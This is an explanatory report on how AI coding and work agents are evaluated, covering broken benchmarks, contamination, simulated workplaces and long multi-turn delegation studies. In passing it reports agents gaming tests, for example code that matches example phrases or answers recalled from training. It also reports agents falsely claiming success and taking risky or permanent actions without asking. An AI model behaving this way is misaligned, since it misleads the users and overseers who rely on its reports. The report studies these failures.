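After its audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Many tests were too strict, but this time engineers also judged that about 9% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. According to Morph, a vendor of coding tools,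 Scale AI released a validated set of 642 tasks in September 2026.

Errors in opposite directions don't reliably cancel out, because they affect some agents more than others. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems by generating plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then writing new tests to catch them. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The original leader fell to fifth, so a buyer who had picked it for its ranking might have picked the wrong agent.

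### Contamination

A model may also do well because it has seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are public. Half of SWE-bench Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from Django, a popular web framework.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out memorized details. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's ID, produced the fix and the line numbers where it belonged. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of these, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't, and correctly identified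 the version of Django that introduced it.

More recent scores raise the same suspicion. If the 82 problems that OpenAI considered flawed were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 solved about 97% of the benchmark, so it must have passed most of them. It may have remembered the original fixes or guessed well from each project's conventions, or the auditors may have been too pessimistic about what a model could infer.

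It is hard to know how many points contamination adds. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on public projects and 14.9% on private commercial ones, whose code models are unlikely to have seen. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Contamination may explain part of these gaps, but the private code may also have been harder.

Agents can also look up answers during a test. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the human fix on GitHub several times, and METR discarded those runs. To prevent such lookups, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes project history from after the date of the issue, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. These precautions don't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

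### Tuning to a format or to visible examples

A model can be unusually good at a benchmark's type of task without having seen any of its problems. Issues in SWE-bench Verified are clearly written, nearly always ask for a small change, and have tests that show whether the change works. Training on thousands of similar problems could raise a model's score without helping it much with a vague request in an unfamiliar codebase.

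Developers also tune models and scaffolds to each other. Brand and Denain reported in 2025 that a version of DeepSeek R1 solved 33% of the problems with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. In October 2026, Morph found three figures cited as the best score on SWE-Bench Pro (51.5%, 61.5% and 89.9%), which came from different scaffolds and sets of tasks.

Agents can overfit to examples while they work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or analysing a database. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent built from scratch, using a written list of requirements and two example cases. It could test its work on the examples repeatedly and see the scores. The researchers then ran the finished product on six unseen cases.

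Five models each attempted the ten tasks once. Eleven of the 50 attempts ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible examples. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

One of the eleven was a database tool by Qwen3.6, a small open model. Its 2,073 lines of code looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran database queries written for those requests. It scored 96 on the examples but failed all six unseen cases, stopping almost immediately with an error in five of them.

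The drop from 90 to 9.9 overstates the overfitting. The attempts were chosen for their high scores on the visible examples, so some drop was likely, and the unseen cases deliberately test written requirements that the examples leave out. But the gap was still large without that selection. When Wang and colleagues had another model build all ten products with more generous time limits, it averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

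Five other tasks asked for improvements to a working agent. They give a cleaner comparison because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of that difference comes from choosing the version that scored best on the visible cases. A user makes the same kind of choice when they try an agent's product on two familiar examples and then trust it with new work.

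Reading the code would not have been enough to spot the failures. Wang and colleagues had a model review the source code of all 50 products without running them. Excluding Qwen3.6's products, those that scored zero on the unseen cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and those that scored above zero averaged 45.8.

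## Agent evaluations built from real work

Much of the work people delegate has no test suite, because no program can check whether a floor plan is usable or an advertisement is worth paying for. To test agents on such work, researchers have to collect realistic assignments and find a way to judge the results.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Brand and Burnham report that each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork by the time of the project.

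The agent receives the client's files and a brief based on the client's original one. In one project from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of its rectangular one. The agent gets a photo and a table of specifications, and has to produce a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

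Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, with no partial credit for work that falls short. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone looked crude and unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept the ring, Fable 5's animated advertisement for a tree-care company, or its floor plan for a home as finished work.

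Many of the projects are long. Freelancers reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, and 30 hours on an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Brand and Burnham attribute much of this time to the fiddly details of multimedia work. The average project took about 29 hours. The median was 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), so a minority of very long projects raises the average.

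When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, or ten projects. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. On the full set, 15.8% would be 38 projects. If the projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from roughly 12% to 21%.

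Some press reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give a slightly higher figure. An early version of the announcement put Fable 5 at 16.1%. 新智元 explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

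Both the model and the test setup changed between the 2.5% and 15.8% results. By mid-2026 the time limit had risen from one hour in the first tests to 24 hours, and agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, and added a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs.

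It also added a second agent as a critic, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. The critic opened the files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for revision until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which charges more per token. The 15.8% is a good estimate of what Fable 5 could do with this support. Someone who pastes the same brief into a chat window may well get worse results.

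It is also unclear how high a human would score, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first. Similarly, maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. If a second freelancer also succeeded 68% of the time, dividing by that rate would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to about 23%. The 68% comes from a different kind of work, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that strict grading doesn't account for most of the failures.

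### Long projects were no harder for the models

METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder for AI, but longer projects weren't harder in the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they took only minutes on some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

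There were too few successes in each group to determine exactly how success varies with job length, but there was no sign of the steep decline that METR found in software. A client with a mix of creative jobs can't safely assume that the short ones are better to delegate.

### Why people still grade the projects

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This was an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned its threshold on four earlier models, whose combined automation rate according to people was 3.3%. They then tried it on two models it had not seen:

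| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That makes it useful for comparing models, but a business relying on its absolute figures would expect two or three times as much acceptable work as it would get.

For example, one client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To catch the defects, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, which requires the same skill with graphical software that the agents doing the work lacked.

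Agents have since become better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, down from about 75. A judge based on a newer model might therefore catch more fakes, though newer models might also make more convincing ones. The threshold would need to be checked against people again each time the models change.

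### Office work in GDPval and APEX-Agents

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wider range of work. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product and chose 44 occupations where much of the work is digital. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

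Experts then compare the agent's output with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest combined score for wins and ties, 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. Brand and Burnham think the combined score is more informative than wins alone, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work.

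At that time the top score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, although it and GDPval compared AI output with human output in much the same way. Brand and Burnham attribute the index's lower score to its longer projects and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. The later finding that longer projects in the index weren't harder for models makes the second explanation more plausible. GDPval's output is mostly text and office files, which models handle much better.

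Some GDPval tasks may also be too easy. Over half of the benchmark's tasks involve research, and agents can search the web. About 5% of all the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened. Tasks can also become harder as web pages disappear, but Brand and Burnham found this problem in only two of the 220 public tasks.

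APEX-Agents, from the AI data company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert about two hours on average. Each comes with a file system that contains far more than the agent needs, including duplicates and half-finished work on other projects. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The file system contains the relevant documents, along with files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe.

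A language model checks the agent's answer against a list of facts. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. This is far below the best score on GDPval, even though the tasks take people less than a third as long. The messy files may partly explain the gap, but the task writers also used language models to help make the tasks harder, and the two benchmarks are scored differently. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffold also held models back. Many of its 79 tools were just wrappers around standard Python tools that the models probably already knew how to use.

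The choice of occupations also matters. In their article on GDPx, Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, and that many ordinary tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. GDPx therefore has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to track the most advanced models, but GDPval's approach is more useful to a letting agent who wants help with tenancy paperwork.

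### Epoch's own staff tasks

An organisation can avoid the problem of choosing representative jobs by testing AI on its own jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed picking tasks that people actually do, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again regularly. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job in February 2026, and the agents failed every task.

The Epoch Automation Reports extended the idea to other staff. For the October edition, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks in five areas:

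- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had to gather information and use tools as an employee would, with one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch graded the output against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Astra did no better than Fable 5.1 on these staff tasks, although it was three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time.

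A score of 65% doesn't mean the models saved 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted the output for any of those tasks, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. Someone would still have had to find and fix each mistake. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

In the research design tasks, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In the pilot experiment that Astra misread, its own settings had left 22% of the runs with no answer. A grader following a rubric might give credit for a clear question, working code and a tidy write-up, even though the conclusion was wrong. Anyone who read only the write-up could easily miss the problem.

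The failure in graphic design was easier to see. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, yet it produced a cluttered graph with so much information that its point was unclear. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. A graph can fail this way without any factual errors, and the model needed to work out from the examples what to leave out. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks.

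The average excludes the basic charting task, which Epoch had dropped and now partly automates in its daily work. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score, and all tasks counted equally, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 68%. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average can then stay low while the organisation hands over more and more work to models.

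None of the six models in the next round, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 17, met the employee standard either. Fable 5.2 fell short despite a large benchmark gain, scoring eight points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The new models may still have been better at the work, because a model that went from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% would still need somebody to correct its output.

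Epoch wrote the tasks, set the standard and judged the results, so the findings may not carry over to an organisation with different work or lower standards. They are still unusually informative about Epoch, because the people who set the standard would have to use the output. Eleven tasks are too few to separate models with similar scores.

The same models can do well over long stretches when the goal is clear. Mantell and Stewart also describe SpireClimb, a benchmark in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire without help, making a long series of decisions by clicking. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest setting, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Slay the Spire defines what counts as winning, whereas an agent designing a chart for Epoch has to work out from examples what counts as success.

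### Agents in simulated workplaces

A few newer benchmarks put the agent inside a workplace with records to search or systems to change. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes one of them, AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, and the information is scattered across thousands of files, including emails, meeting transcripts, Slack conversations and large data exports.

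Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, every model scored below 50%. A low rate of full completion is unsurprising when a task has many criteria.

Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, which a user would probably notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining information from several sources. A manager may have to go through the same emails and transcripts as the agent to catch such a mistake. The mistakes in a better model's work can therefore take longer to find, even if there are fewer of them.

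Surge AI's tax assignments also scatter the facts across many files, and the results differ from general rankings. On Surge AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, although they tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8%, just ahead of Fable 5.1 with 9.6%. If each model had five attempts at every assignment, Sonnet's lead is three attempts out of 250, which is weak evidence that it is better at tax. Opus's lead over Astra is larger, but still only 11 attempts.

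The 95% pass mark is less strict than requiring full completion. But unless the criteria are suitably weighted, an attempt whose only error is a serious one could still pass.

AutomationBench tests whether an agent leaves a company's records in the right state. Each task starts a small simulated business with customer records, emails, spreadsheets and support cases, then gives the agent a request that an operations employee might receive. The benchmark has more than 600 private test tasks in six areas of business, and its simulated companies use 47 apps. On the human resources tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 43.33%.

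Zapier grades only the resulting data and ignores the agent's reply. If the agent reports that it has updated a customer's record, it gets credit only if the record has changed. This prevents agents from getting credit for false claims of success, which Zapier often found in failed runs. But agents also get no credit for giving a useful warning or asking what an ambiguous request meant. In a real office, a good question before a mass email to customers could be more useful than a quick attempt.

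### Why even these tasks are too self-contained

The table compares the four evaluations whose designs are described most fully above. In all four, the agent works without human help once it has the assignment.

| Evaluation | Source of tasks | Context supplied | Grader | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | Brief and necessary files | Human evaluators | Share of projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
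| GDPval | Tasks written by experts in 44 occupations | Prompt and necessary files, with web access | Experts in the occupation | Share of comparisons won or tied |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | Prompt and a file system with irrelevant material | Language model | Checks against a rubric of facts |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work by Epoch staff | About what a new employee gets, with a workspace and Google account | Epoch, by its employee standard | Average share of requirements met |

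The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic source of tasks, because clients paid for the work. But a finished project is easier to describe than a new one. The original client may have left something out, changed the brief or discovered what she wanted only after seeing a draft. Reviewers checked that each project's instructions and materials were complete before adding it to the benchmark, so an agent taking the test doesn't have to find out what is missing.

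Supplying only the necessary files gives the agent a hint, because it doesn't have to decide which documents to trust. The couple with the tax papers can't supply such a folder, because deciding what belongs in it is part of the job. Brand and Burnham point out that a small set of files is more natural for freelance projects, which usually come with less context than office work.

APEX-Agents includes irrelevant material that its designers added, and Brand and Burnham couldn't say how realistic the resulting mess was. A real office's files have a history, so a draft may be out of date because of a phone call that nobody wrote down. Brand and Burnham also note that all three benchmarks they examined remove private and proprietary information, which may make the data simpler.

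Human graders don't fully solve the problem of missing context either. A paying client knows what the work is for and has to live with the result. The Remote Labor Index tells its evaluators to take a reasonable client's point of view, but Brand and Burnham found little information about how the benchmarks help evaluators do this or keep them from judging by superficial qualities. The same report can be good enough for an internal discussion but unacceptable as advice to a customer, and a grader who sees only the report may not know which it was for.

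Complete instructions and tidy files probably raise scores on these tests, but the lack of feedback can lower them. A client might look at Fable 5's ring, ask for better prongs and get an acceptable version an hour later. The benchmark would record a failure whether the agent could fix the prongs after one comment or would still get them wrong after ten. That difference could matter more than the quality of the first attempt to someone deciding whether to delegate the job.

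Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, mainly for isolated tasks. They don't think even very high scores would show that AI could take over whole jobs. They compare the likely effect to what coding agents have done to programming, where people spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning and delegating them and checking the results.

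## Laboratory tests of long conversations and repeated delegation

In the work-based evaluations, an agent gets its whole assignment at the start and hands in one set of results. Many people instead explain a job in stages and ask for one change after another. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effects of delegating this way by keeping the task the same and changing only the form of the interaction.

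### One question split across several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together gave the same information. A model received either the full instruction in one message or the pieces over several turns. A second language model simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could respond to the tested model's questions.

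One of the instructions is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour after melting, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60 and, finally, that some melt. A model that waits for the last message has the same calculation to do as before, but one that answers after the fourth will probably give three hours, and must then replace that answer after the fifth message.

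The other tasks included writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction, and found that splitting the instructions lowered scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models kept 95.1% of their original scores when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording involved in splitting wasn't the main cause of the drop.

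Laban and colleagues measured a model's best-case ability by its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its inconsistency by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. The models could usually still solve the problems, but much less dependably. Best-case ability fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Part of this contrast comes from how ability and consistency are measured. On a pass/fail task, two successes in ten runs are enough for a full best-case score. By this definition, a model that drops from ten successes to three has lost consistency but no ability. For someone who makes only one attempt, the chance of success would still fall from 100% to 30%.

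Simple remedies helped only a little. Setting temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points with full instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with split ones. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, and restating everything in a final message raised it to 76.6, compared with 93.0 with full instructions. In the paper's conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that in the final message the model was also told its earlier answers were wrong, which a real user might not know. They recommend gathering all the requirements into one message and starting a new conversation.

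Laban and colleagues also describe the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. Few people would reveal a maths problem one fact at a time. But when they split some of the more complex instructions into just two pieces, GPT-4o's gap rose from 19 to 49 points. The scoring also favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

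### Newer models and their own earlier answers

Newer models still do worse when instructions are split across several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated their test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by 33%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

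*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports another test on the same six types of task. Splitting the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5's by 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o's by 19.3. These are absolute losses, so they aren't comparable with the 39% and 33%, which are relative to each model's original score. Grok scored highest with full instructions but didn't have the smallest loss. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show how much of the problem remains in the best current models.

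Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem, as research on self-conditioning would suggest. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but there were large effects in both directions. On pass/fail tasks, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now passed, while 195 of the 1,329 that had passed now failed. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software tools and fell by 13 points on programming, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping.

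They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the effect of the replies, because each conversation had about six replacements and rerunning a conversation can itself change the outcome. Li and colleagues checked for this with one small model, Qwen3-14B, by comparing edited replays with unedited ones. Of 219 edits, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference. So some earlier replies do cause harm, but deleting all earlier replies would also remove useful work.

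Researchers disagree somewhat about what kind of failure this is. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users intend and what models understand, rather than to a lack of capability. A training experiment supports the view that the models have the capability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to give the same answers in split conversations as they gave when they had the full instruction. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance without learning from any stronger model.

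### Edits that should cancel out

Damage can also build up when every instruction is complete. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, the model splits a nonprofit's accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. Any difference in content between the result and the original is damage.

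Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from Python code to recipes and music notation. It uses real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, each accompanied by related files that the model doesn't need. For each field, they wrote a program that compares content and ignores harmless changes. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not change the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably.

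Each model made ten pairs of edits in a row, always working from its own previous output. Every edit took place in a new session, so earlier conversation could not confuse the model. The table shows how much of the original content survived, on average, for six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
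| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would have looked equal in a short test, but their scores were 16 points apart after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 continued to do damage in a longer run, and its score was below 60% after 100 edits.

Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% or more of each model's total loss. With GPT-5.4, 14% of documents had such a drop in the first pair of edits, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. Someone who stopped checking after finding the first result sound would therefore often miss serious damage later. The best models' errors may also be harder to spot, because those models mostly altered content, while weaker models mostly deleted it.

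Results varied widely by field. In Python, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats such as textile patterns. Splitting, merging and categorising material caused more damage than small local changes.

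Longer documents and irrelevant files increased the accumulated damage. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of a 1,000-token document over 20 edits, but only 60% of a 10,000-token one. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

In the main experiment, models had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which let them change one line and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with the tools, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The scaffold was basic, so this is weak evidence about polished products such as Claude Code. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit office documents and PDFs, also found that tools don't prevent the problem. Agents made edits that looked right locally but lost track of page order or damaged formulas and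 styles elsewhere in the file.

The 20 edits in DELEGATE-52 are mostly substantial reorganisations, so a user who asks for 20 small corrections should expect less damage. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast, with OpenAI's models improving from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The method also shows only whether the model could get back to the original, not whether the halfway result was good.

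### When an agent should ask first

An agent can also perfectly carry out an edit that its user never wanted. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models check with the user first when they should. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

In one scenario, the user wants generated files cleared out of a downloads folder. The proposed action is to move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user could recover it for 30 days. A second scenario is identical except that the action deletes the thumbnail permanently. The benchmark has 48 such pairs. The scenarios in each pair differ in whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result.

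Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. A majority agreed on 149 of them, choosing to act in 69, ask permission in 71, ask for a fact in eight and refuse in one. All three agreed on only 79, so the labels are a reference point rather than correct answers. The table shows how often ten models acted when the majority would have held back, and how often they held back when the majority would have acted.

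| Model | Acted too readily | Held back too often |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

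The models differed much more in how readily they acted than in how often they held back unnecessarily. But these figures depend partly on the format of the question. When the same decision was presented in five equivalent ways, how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

Agreement with the students is also a poor sign of good judgment. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs, while the models reacted to the changed feature in 46% to 71% of pairs. The models nearly always reacted when the user hadn't requested an action, but they barely reacted to who would see the result.

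All ten models asked the user less often when Pochampally had them carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools than when they only judged proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious judge in the table, fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The second test also hid the proposed action and didn't mention permission, so it is unclear what caused the drop. Still, the drop is a good reason not to use the table to predict how agents behave in real use, where users do report agents acting without asking.

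Clear rules helped a lot. When a written policy settled what to do, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. A user who writes "never delete anything permanently without asking me" may therefore get much better behaviour than one who relies on the agent's discretion, but users can only write such rules for problems they foresee.

### Memory over long sessions

Long sessions are also difficult because a model has to find and use information from much earlier. Most of the split instructions, including the conversation, fitted within about 8,000 tokens, so length didn't confuse the models there. But *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that longer input alone made them less reliable, even on simple tasks.

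A model that accepts a million tokens can't necessarily recall all of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a personal site's compilation of published results, gives March 2026 scores on a test of retrieving several items from a very long text. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts from about half a million to a million tokens long. All three providers advertised the same million-token limit.

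Long jobs require more than remembering facts. Scale AI's MultiChallenge tests whether models follow earlier instructions, recall what the user said and revise work consistently across turns. GPT-5 scored 63.19 on an updated version, within 2.5 points of the other leading models of the time. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether models still use earlier evidence correctly as a conversation changes. Its results varied widely, with retention rates of 94.0% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

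These tests measure the model more than the product built on it. An agent that keeps notes in a file may remember a client's deadline that it would otherwise lose track of in a long conversation, provided it wrote the deadline down correctly.

### Simulated users and real people

Conversation experiments usually use language models to simulate users, because paying people to hold 200,000 conversations would be very expensive. But these models don't behave like typical customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 models with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

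With people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. These simulators tended to supply details early and stay polite when things went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the role-playing instructions.

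The same study casts doubt on τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks the final state of the company's records. Of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 71% to be successes, and of those that passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. People's judgments may also be wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

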